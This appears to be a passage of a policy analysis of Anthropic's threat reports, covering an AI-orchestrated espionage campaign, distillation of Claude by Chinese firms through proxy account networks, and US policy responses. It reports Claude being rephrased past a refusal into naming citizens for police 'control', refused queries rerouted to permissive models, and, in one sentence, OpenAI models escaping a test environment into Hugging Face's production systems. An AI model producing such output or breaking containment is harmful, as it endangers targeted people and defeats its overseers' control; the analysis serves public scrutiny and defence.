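Security professionals were much less impressed than Congress. Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, which reports on hacking campaigns normally include. These are traces such as network addresses, domain names and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, and other organisations search their own records for them to find out whether the same attackers have targeted them. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders therefore could not tell whether they too had been victims. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing his readers could act on. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*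 quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling it "a marketing stunt".

The Stack compared Anthropic's disclosure unfavorably with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier on another suspected Chinese group that used language models. Volexity's report included indicators of compromise.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to release them publicly. This partly answers the critics, but they were right on this point. Private sharing reaches the large companies that protect many others, and it doesn't show the attackers which of their servers investigators have found. But it doesn't help a chemical manufacturer that has no agreement with anyone. By November the accounts were long closed and the group knew that Anthropic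 had caught it, so there was less left to protect. Anthropic has since published domains, network addresses and malware names in other cases, which suggests that it could have released at least some here.

Their second complaint was about how much the AI had contributed. Beaumont said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but objected that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had sped up and which standard tools could have done as well. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures. Klein conceded that the operation was "not fully automatic" and said that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude tested them. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

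Easterly's questions about this operation remain open, but later evidence has weakened the general doubt that AI agents could manage long sequences of steps in an attack. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that in eighteen months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. They also recount how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On GTG-1002, they report the view of independent analysts, who found the tools unsophisticated but the orchestration and volume new. That view seems fair. It is consistent with Beaumont's assessment of the techniques and does not undermine Anthropic's main claim, since even routine attacks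 are a problem when one operator can do the work of ten.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence" but published no grounds for doing so. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence, since they are easy to imitate and a private contractor keeps them too. Overlapping infrastructure can be strong evidence, but outsiders would need to see it, and Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded that China does not support hacking. No government agency publicly confirmed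 the attribution at the December hearing, where all four witnesses came from companies. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described the campaign as the work of a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

Some critics found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner was likely to catch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But Graham testified that the group had used a sophisticated network to avoid detection. A more mundane explanation is that Claude was good at writing code and the operators expected to avoid being caught for a while. Anthropic's later cases make this more plausible, as they include Chinese police units and military researchers who used Claude for everyday work despite the ban on access from China.

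### The charge of regulatory capture

After Senator Chris Murphy responded to the disclosure by calling for AI regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that seek rules to keep out their competitors. LeCun accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

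Open-weight developers would be unable to comply with a law requiring every developer to detect and cut off hackers, although Anthropic could. Anthropic was able to stop GTG-1002 because the group had to send every request through Anthropic's servers, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has no accounts to ban once people have downloaded it. LeCun was hardly neutral either, since his own employer had released many open-weight models.

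The report fits the accusation badly, because it describes a failure of safeguards on a closed model and asks for no legislation. It recommends that security teams use AI for defence, that developers keep investing in safeguards and that the industry share information about threats. If it promotes anything, it promotes defensive AI, and it mentions that Anthropic's own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. Congress talked mainly about information sharing. When the US government did restrict foreign access to advanced models, in June 2026, its order applied to Anthropic's own models. None of this shows what Anthropic's executives hoped for, and the company does favour some regulation. But LeCun offered no evidence that the facts in the report were false, and a report can be accurate even if the company that published it stands to benefit.

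A better reason for caution is Anthropic's record of overstatement. The Stack reports that in 2024 the company's head of security advertised the ability of its Opus model to find complex vulnerabilities in source code. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, showed that the model had apparently invented both the bug and the fix. Anthropic also overstated the request rate that it corrected in November 2025.

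### The misuse reports of 2026

Anthropic's later reports answer some of the criticism. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches the users' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques, whose absence had annoyed readers in November. 67.3 percent of the accounts used AI for offensive tools such as malware (Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, 2026). The share may be quite different among the users Anthropic didn't catch.

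The larger addition, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came in September 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and propaganda to surveillance, fraud, weapons and biology, and has a long section on extraction. Its main claim about hacking is that the method used in GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, including lone activists and criminals, partly because anyone can now download similar control programs. The table lists some of the cases.

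| Case | Whom Anthropic holds responsible | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking operators, consistent with the known espionage group Midnight Blizzard | Targeting more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and breaking into some of them; rebuilding malware whenever security products detected it |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, two of them undergraduates | Targeting about 50 organisations; searching for unknown flaws in security products |
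| GTG-14010 | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Profiling Uyghurs in Syria and trying to recruit informants |
| GTG-17002 | A Chinese defence researcher with links to military institutes | Software for suppressing air defences, with 12 targets in Taiwan as the default scenario |
| GTG-87001 | A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket, whose test flight apparently failed |
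| GTG-84002 | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | A covert campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and UN investigators |

Anthropic is more careful about attribution here than it was in November 2025. It attaches different levels of confidence to different cases and often states what it could not confirm. It identifies operators in the Changsha group and calls the work espionage, but names no state sponsor. The inclusion of the United Arab Emirates, a US partner, counts against the suspicion that Anthropic only names culprits whom it is politically convenient to blame in Washington.

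Several cases have some outside support, which GTG-1002 lacked. Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on how the Russian group infected hotel guests' devices through the hotels' wireless networks. Investigators at All Eyes on Wagner tipped Anthropic off to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. OpenAI supplied the lead for a case in Kenya by warning of an operator who had returned to its platform. Such leads are the most useful thing that developers' reports can add to one another, because an operator banned by one developer can move to another.

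For governments, the weapons and biology cases are the main novelty. Anthropic observes that outsiders have usually had to reconstruct foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. In the Yemeni case, it saw the engineers return to Claude within hours of the failed test to ask what had gone wrong. Anthropic also passed intelligence to US authorities or other partners in several cases, including an Iranian effort to track American naval forces from public data. A commercial AI developer has in effect become a collector of foreign intelligence, without the legal mandate or oversight of a government agency.

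Anthropic discloses more about some of the people it exposes than about others. In five biology cases, it withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because it did not claim that they meant harm and feared that naming them could hurt them. But it published the field of study of the two students in Changsha, the province of their university, one student's past internship and the firm where that student was applying for a job. Their classmates could probably identify them from these details, and no court has tested the evidence against them.

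Readers still cannot check most of the report against the logs. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic again said things "that cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without questioning them. The published indicators only partly address this complaint. They help a victim recognise an attacker but do not show that the attacker used Claude, or for how much of the work.

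The report is more open than its predecessor about Anthropic's own failures. In one Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused a request from a police academic but, after some rephrasing, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Bans did not always last. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a reselling platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service, and informed governments and other AI laboratories. The operator returned within days and soon adapted the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models.

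## Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies

Anthropic made its own complaint about extraction in a public post on 23 February 2026, three months after it disclosed the espionage campaign. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. On 10 June it accused a much larger company, Alibaba, in a letter to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export control legislation and had a hearing on AI coming up. White House officials also received the letter. The public learned of it two weeks later, chiefly through a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) and a Bloomberg report by Eastland, *Anthropic accuses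 Alibaba of ‘illicitly’ accessing AI models*. Both the post and the letter included figures, which the public accounts of OpenAI's memo lack.

### The evidence against each company

Much of what Anthropic says the companies wanted involves agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. The table lists Anthropic's original claims.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills sought | Evidence linking the traffic to the company |
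|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading of answers; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods and synchronised timing across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot (maker of Kimi) | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
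| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding; using and coordinating tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba (maker of Qwen) | 28.8 million | Software engineering; agents' reasoning | None in the Reuters and Bloomberg accounts of the letter |

Request metadata is information sent with a prompt, such as a user name or the version of the software that sent it. Some of it can remain when a request passes through a reseller, because the customer's own software adds it. If the metadata from DeepSeek and Moonshot included work email addresses, the attribution is very strong. But Anthropic did not publish which details it matched, so readers cannot tell whether it found an email address or weaker evidence, such as a common surname.

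The timing evidence against MiniMax would be weak by itself, since engineers at any company may use a coding model more heavily before a launch. The case is unusual because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow events from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. An API customer can easily switch models by editing a name in its requests, but the move suggests that whoever ran the campaign was following Anthropic's releases and wanted data from the strongest model available. Anthropic did not name the new Claude model or the MiniMax model, or say when it closed the accounts. It may have let some of the collection continue to study it.

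The February post also gives no dates or network addresses for any of the three campaigns, and it doesn't name the proxy services or the partners who corroborated some of the findings. Anthropic did not explain how it decided which exchanges to count. It published one example prompt, written to resemble the real ones, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A consultant could send the same prompt, so Anthropic's case depends on the fact that variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill.

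That is a sensible thing to look for, but some innocent customers would match it too. A company that builds a product on Claude also sends the same template repeatedly with different data, normally from one account in its own name. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies, so a Chinese company would have to spread even ordinary traffic over false accounts. To tell such a company from a distiller, Anthropic has to look at what the prompts ask for and whether the answers would be useful for training. Outsiders have seen almost none of those prompts and answers.

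Anthropic gave more detail about Alibaba in its September 2026 misuse report. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to their requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then converted the results into training data for Qwen. Anthropic said they also used Claude to help build Alibaba's internal systems for developing models. If so, Anthropic presumably saw some of Alibaba's own code, which would identify the customer better than any payment record. Anthropic did not say whether it relied on such code to identify Alibaba, only that it had "high confidence" in the attribution. In the same week, three US agencies named all four companies in an advisory on distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

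Alibaba was the first Chinese technology conglomerate that Anthropic accused in this way, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The letter made two further claims that need some care, one of them about the attack's size. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic itself, which its own logs can support. According to Eastland, the claim was that it was the largest by a Chinese company on the work of the leading US laboratories, and Anthropic would need its competitors' logs to know that.

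The other claim was that distillation would help China reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, whose release Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. In September Anthropic reported that Alibaba had targeted two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and that Anthropic had seen no attempts by anyone to distil Mythos Preview. The connection with Mythos is therefore that better Chinese models now would make a Chinese equivalent come sooner, though a senator could easily take the claim to mean that Alibaba had been extracting Mythos itself.

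### What the numbers mean

The three February totals add up to about 16.55 million exchanges. Divided among 24,000 accounts, that is roughly 690 for each. The Alibaba figures work out at about 1,150 per account. From 22 April to 5 June is 45 days, counting both ends, so Alibaba's average was

$$\frac{28{,}800{,}000}{45} = 640{,}000 \text{ exchanges a day}$$

or about seven every second. Spread over 25,000 accounts, it comes to only 26 a day for each.

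Twenty-six requests a day would not make anyone suspicious. A programming agent sends a new request whenever it has read a file or run a test, so one engineer can easily generate hundreds in a working day. If each engineer generated 200, it would take 3,200 engineers to produce 640,000 exchanges a day, which is not an absurd number for a company of Alibaba's size. The volume that dominated the coverage in June could therefore have come from many Alibaba employees using Claude to write ordinary software without Anthropic's knowledge. The fixed instruction to write out the reasoning is better evidence of extraction, since an engineer who just wants working code has little use for it. Anthropic made that detail public three months after it wrote to the senators.

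Use also varied more between accounts than the averages show. Some accounts must have lasted for hours before Anthropic banned them. According to Anthropic, the Alibaba campaign at its peak sent nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 each. The February accounts varied too. Anthropic wrote that Moonshot used "hundreds" of them. If that means fewer than a thousand, Moonshot's accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, and those of the other two companies averaged fewer than 600.

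DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were 0.9 percent of the February total, compared with about 21 percent for Moonshot and 79 percent for MiniMax. The press still treated the story as one about DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) put DeepSeek first in the headline and left out Moonshot, which had about 23 times as many exchanges. When Reuters looked back on the post in June, it described a campaign by DeepSeek "and two other Chinese AI labs". DeepSeek was the name readers knew, and Anthropic had also listed it first. A reader of the headlines would have got the relative scale of the three campaigns backwards. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their value. DeepSeek used only several thousand reasoning traces for the first stage of R1, so 150,000 well-chosen answers could be worth more than millions of carelessly chosen ones.

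Anthropic's September figures were much larger than its February ones. It counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have matched its February total in little more than four hours. For May to July, Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot and over 151 million from Alibaba.

The 151 million should not be added to the 28.8 million in the June letter, because the two periods overlap by five weeks. Even if the later count includes every exchange in the letter, at least 122 million were new. Either the campaign grew much larger after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic did not say which. The first explanation would suggest that publicity does not deter extraction.

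The September totals for "distillation" probably include a good deal of simple resale. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. They saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the immediate purpose was to serve a customer. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If it kept up that rate for three months, relayed requests would account for about an eighth of its 23 million total. Anthropic did not publish enough information to make even this rough an estimate for DeepSeek.

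### The proxy networks

None of the four companies could open an account themselves, so they went through resellers. Anthropic calls the resellers' systems "hydra clusters". A single service controls thousands of accounts, some with Anthropic and some with the cloud companies that also sell access to Claude. Its software distributes incoming prompts among them. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it, and the customer may not notice. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

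These services exist because many people in China want to use American models, mostly for ordinary purposes. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists and small resellers among the paying customers. Suppliers forge identity documents to pass the American companies' checks. If a check must be done in person, agents travel to poor countries and recruit real people to complete it. The services also use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to its account, so legitimate Anthropic customers pay for some of the usage.

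The mixture of users makes attribution harder. The 20,000-account network combined distillation with unrelated customers' requests, so Anthropic could not attribute everything an account did to a laboratory and had to sort the exchanges individually or in groups. The accuracy of its estimate of 16 million exchanges depends on that sorting, but Anthropic has not described its method or given an error rate. The networks also serve several laboratories at once. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts and moved to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests for DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi.

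According to Anthropic, some proxy services that sell access to Claude also store their customers' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts to AI laboratories. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on transcripts bought from such services. Because a laboratory that buys transcripts doesn't prompt Claude itself, Anthropic's detection systems, which search its traffic for patterns of collection, would find only ordinary use, such as a student asking for help with an essay.

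Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic took this as a sign that MiniMax built the service to harvest conversations. That may be right, but a reseller has a simpler reason to leave out Chinese models, since people in China can buy them directly, so the concealed ownership is more suspicious than the choice of models.

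### The argument about chips

Anthropic used the February post to argue that extraction strengthens the case for chip controls, in roughly these steps:

1. Export controls on chips are meant to preserve an American lead in AI.
2. Chinese laboratories have advanced quickly in spite of the controls, and some observers conclude that clever engineering can get around them.
3. In fact the advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".
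4. The advances are therefore not evidence that the controls fail.
5. Extraction on a large scale itself requires advanced chips.
6. Restricting chips therefore limits both ordinary training and extraction, so the discovery of extraction makes the case for controls stronger.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the post does not establish. Sixteen million exchanges are evidence that laboratories tried to collect a lot of data, but finding out how much the data improved their models would require comparing a model trained with it to the same model trained without it. These exchanges also cannot explain progress that came before them. The third step also makes the policy hard to test, because either outcome can be counted in favour of chip controls unless somebody independently measures how much extraction contributes. If Chinese laboratories fell behind, that would be taken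 to mean that the controls are working. If they kept up, that would be taken to mean that they are copying and the controls should be tighter.

Step five is more doubtful than it looks, because distillation probably takes little computing power. Collecting the answers takes hardly any on the distiller's side, since Claude runs on hardware that Anthropic owns or rents. The distiller needs chips to train on what it has collected. If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges came to 2,000 tokens (a guess), the total would be about 58 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the base version of V3 on 14.8 trillion. The computation for this kind of training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so one pass over Alibaba's entire collection would take about 0.4 percent as much computation as the original training of a model of the same size. If the exchanges were ten times as long, it would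 take about 4 percent. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the US agencies' September advisory put the amount six Chinese companies had extracted since 2024 in the "billions of tokens", which also suggests that training on it would take little computation.

Chips matter much more if the laboratory uses Claude to write tasks or mark answers for reinforcement learning, because the student model must then generate millions of attempts itself, as R1-Zero did, on the laboratory's own hardware. Whatever the method, the laboratory must first train a decent base model for the extracted data to improve. Anthropic's conclusion therefore has some merit, since chip controls limit how good a model a laboratory can build from extracted answers, though they do very little to stop the extraction.

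This also explains why the existing controls did not help Anthropic directly. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying that querying a model through an API "is not exporting the model". The model's answers leave the United States, but the chips and weights stay where they are. A remedy for extraction itself would have to cover remote access or punish the companies that extract capabilities, which would require new rules or a different use of existing ones.

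### The claim about lost safeguards

Anthropic's second public argument was that extracted models lose Claude's safeguards and can then end up with the Chinese military and intelligence services. Some of those safeguards are separate from the model. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that monitor Claude's traffic and block dangerous requests, and it can ban accounts. A student model cannot learn these protections from Claude's answers. Claude is also trained to refuse certain requests. A student could learn to refuse from examples, but a distiller who asks only about programming will collect few refusals and may discard them.

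For the finished model to be unsafe, it must also have gained dangerous abilities from the extraction, and its developer must have failed to add protections of its own. Anthropic said in September that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one became more useful for dangerous work in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, apparently because its general reasoning improved. If this is true, a laboratory could end up with a more dangerous model without asking Claude any dangerous questions. Anthropic reported the result without describing the experiments, so outsiders cannot yet tell how large the effect is.

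Anthropic believes that DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders in order to teach its own models to avoid such topics. DeepSeek was evidently able and willing to put restrictions that the Chinese government cares about on a model trained partly with Claude's help. A Chinese developer could add safeguards against biological weapons in the same way, so Anthropic's real worry must be that it will choose not to.

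The best support for that worry came from a company outside the original four. Researchers at Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect solutions from Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, the researchers then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. In this case, a laboratory was seeking hacking skills in particular. The episode also suggests that safeguards on a model can limit what other models learn from its answers, at least as long as every strong model has them.

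Google took a calmer view of the risk. Earlier in February it had disclosed an extraction attempt on its Gemini models involving more than 100,000 prompts, about the size of the DeepSeek campaign. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying that such attacks do not typically endanger average users and that the risk falls mostly on developers and service providers. The two companies may have had different harms in mind, since Google was writing about the security of its service and Anthropic about what others might build later. But Anthropic's September findings show one way ordinary users can suffer. People who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek had their documents, and in some cases working passwords, sent to an American company. One customer whom Anthropic judged to be affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu.

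### Anthropic's defences and requests

In February Anthropic announced that it had built classifiers to recognise extraction in API traffic, including attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning, and tools to find accounts that work together. It had tightened checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes distillers had most often exploited to open accounts. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for paying customers.

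Alibaba's campaign began two months later and was about 1.7 times as large as the other three combined. The defences didn't stop a determined company with money, though the larger size may partly reflect better detection. By September Anthropic had started trying to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it could remove the whole group. It can also demand proof of identity from users who show signs of reselling or of being in an unsupported country.

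Other changes make the reasoning harder to steal. Claude now produces a summary of its reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for getting a model to reveal its reasoning. This restriction can also hinder some honest developers who edit conversations, and Toner had warned the Senate in April about defences that get in the way of legitimate customers.

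Anthropic's requests to the government were vague in February, when it called for "rapid, coordinated action" by industry and policymakers, but its June letter was much more specific. Anthropic asked for clearer antitrust guidance so that American companies could share more information about distillation, according to Eastland. It also restated its support for controls on advanced chips and asked the government to penalise companies that use distillation to build competing models. It noted that Alibaba's campaign came after an April White House memo condemning the practice, and that the Pentagon had just added Alibaba to its list of companies with alleged military ties. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, wanted Congress to impose penalties through "export controls on advanced American compute", Osmonbekov reports.

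The request about antitrust fits the problem best, because companies that share information can follow a proxy service from one developer to the next. Competitors worry about antitrust law when they discuss which customers to refuse, so asking for guidance is reasonable. The request about chips goes far beyond the conduct in the letter, since it would also affect Chinese companies that have never opened a false account and the American firms that sell to them. Anthropic had its own stake in the matter, with a stock market listing planned for later in the year.

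### How the companies responded

Alibaba gave Bloomberg no comment and did not immediately answer Reuters. Its shares fell by as much as 4.8 percent in Hong Kong the next day. The company's silence is hard to interpret. In the same week, it sued the Pentagon over the military list and said it had no ties to China's armed forces, so it is willing to contest some American accusations. But its lawyers may well have told it not to comment on other matters during that lawsuit.

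Neither The Hacker News's report on the February post nor AsiaOne's June article repeating the accusations includes a reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. The three companies could have answered without revealing much. Moonshot, for instance, could have said whether the senior staff in question used Claude, and for what. In China, Caixin's headline on the September report, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), was about the leak of Chinese users' data to Anthropic, which may embarrass the companies at home more than an accusation of copying American models.

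Others defended Alibaba. The state-run Global Times, in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian said that distillation is a standard technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" for others. The article also accuses Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, although Anthropic had written to senators, not filed a suit. Distillation is standard, but Tian's defence does not address the false accounts or the breach of Anthropic's terms. Eleven weeks after the article appeared, Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies that had trained on Claude's answers.

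## The White House memo and the model theft bill

In April 2026 the US government took up the companies' complaints about extraction. Two Republicans introduced a bill in the House on 15 April, the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, and the White House published a memo on the same subject the next day. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they had detected extraction from China on their platforms. According to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic feared that users in China were making less safe copies of their products that could undercut their prices and draw away customers.

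### What the memo commits the government to

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, addressed the memo, known as NSTM-4, to the heads of all executive departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Kratsios wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. He said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its own rules) to expose proprietary information.

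He also conceded that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", a line that Asia Times quotes but most of the coverage left out. He warned instead that foreign companies could release products that seem about as good on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic had claimed in February that China's advances depended in significant part on extraction. If the copies only look as good on some tests, extraction threatens American sales more than the American lead in AI.

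Kratsios also argued on safety grounds that distillers can strip out security protocols and undo the mechanisms that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A July 2025 executive order made neutrality and truth-seeking the administration's standards for the AI that federal agencies buy. The rest of his safety argument is similar to Anthropic's argument about lost safeguards and has the same weaknesses.

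The memo names no companies, as Defense One (2026) notes, and it is unclear how much of it rests on the government's own intelligence. Its figure of "tens of thousands" of accounts is the same order of magnitude as the 24,000 that Anthropic had reported two months earlier. In the memo, Kratsios referred to information in the government's possession, which he called "evidence" on X. That information may have come from intercepts or informants, or from the companies' briefings. If it came from the briefings, the memo adds the government's authority to the companies' claims but no new information.

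Kratsios committed the government to sharing information about extraction campaigns with American developers, working with them on best practices for detecting and stopping extraction, and exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. The information sharing may be the most useful of these, because until then most information had flowed from the companies to the government. For example, if a developer sees a thousand accounts behaving alike, an intelligence agency might know who owns the reseller behind them.

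The memo imposes no penalty. In a post on X quoted by MeriTalk, Kratsios promised that "we will be taking action to protect American innovation", which is much firmer than the memo's language about exploring measures. His office advises the President and has no power to license exports or impose sanctions, so any penalty had to come from another part of the government. Diplomacy may also have encouraged caution. The Next Web points out that the memo came three weeks before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

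The State Department also reportedly instructed American diplomats to warn other governments about extraction. Such a warning could be useful because the proxy services recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks, which local police can investigate and Anthropic cannot. But many of these governments are also deciding whether their agencies should use cheap Chinese models or expensive American ones, so the warning also serves as advice about which to buy. They are even less able than Congress to check it.

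### What the model theft bill would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 8283, came in April from Bill Huizenga of Michigan and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China. Huizenga filed another version in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It is nearly identical, except that it moves responsibility for the main assessment and the public list of offenders from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

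Despite the bill's title, its operative definition covers querying a model, not breaking in and copying its weights. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The querying must also involve getting around access controls (such as a geographical ban), using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or violating terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. The definition excludes training that the owner permits, so ordinary distillation stays legal.

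Officials can rarely observe what a customer does with a model's answers, so the bill lets them infer the purpose from the circumstances. They may consider the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, whether the queries concentrate on particular capabilities, whether several accounts are coordinated, and whether the activity matches another model's development schedule. This evidence closely resembles what Anthropic published in February and has the same weakness. Engineers who use Claude through false accounts to write ordinary software could produce a similar pattern.

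The bill can apply to foreigners in any country, though the debate has focused on China. Its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person or organisation in China or Russia, or controlled by one there, and any foreign person anywhere who conducts an extraction attack. A doctoral student in Toronto who trains a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would meet the definition, but an American start-up that did the same would not, because the bill only covers foreigners.

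The table sets out the main steps in the June text.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | What is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who has extracted capabilities and who supplied the accounts | 180 days | Commerce must complete it |
| Report to Congress | 210 days, then yearly updates for three years | Commerce must send an unclassified report, which may have a classified annex |
| Best practices for detection and response | 210 days | Commerce must publish them |
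| Entity List decision | 210 days | The End-User Review Committee must vote but need not list anyone |
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | None | Commerce must keep it and publish it online for up to five years |
| Confidential channel for developers | None | Commerce must set it up; companies choose whether to use it |
| Blocking sanctions | None | Nothing; the President may impose them |

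Commerce would carry out the assessment with the other agencies on its export policy committee, mainly State, Defense and Energy. Besides naming offenders, it would have to identify any foreign government bodies that gave them material help, estimate the number of attempted attacks over the previous two calendar years, and assess the economic and security harm the successful ones did to the United States. It would also have to examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting extraction. No agency had published a comparable assessment when Huizenga introduced the bill.

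The public list would name those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. Commerce could not publish a developer's confidential information without its express permission, so an entry might contain little more than a name. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for a company to see the evidence against it or ask for removal. Proxy services would appear only if they had conducted or directed attacks themselves.

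Account suppliers could still face the Entity List vote and the sanctions. The bill calls them "fraudulent account network providers" and defines them as foreign entities that knowingly supply accounts to entities of concern whose location would otherwise lead a model's owner to turn them away. It exempts services that only disguise a user's location to allow free expression. But a person in China counts as an entity of concern whatever they use the model for, so a reseller in Shenzhen whose customers are all students writing essays would qualify. An independent supplier of forged accounts in a country such as Kenya might not, because the assessment is meant to identify providers that are themselves entities of concern.

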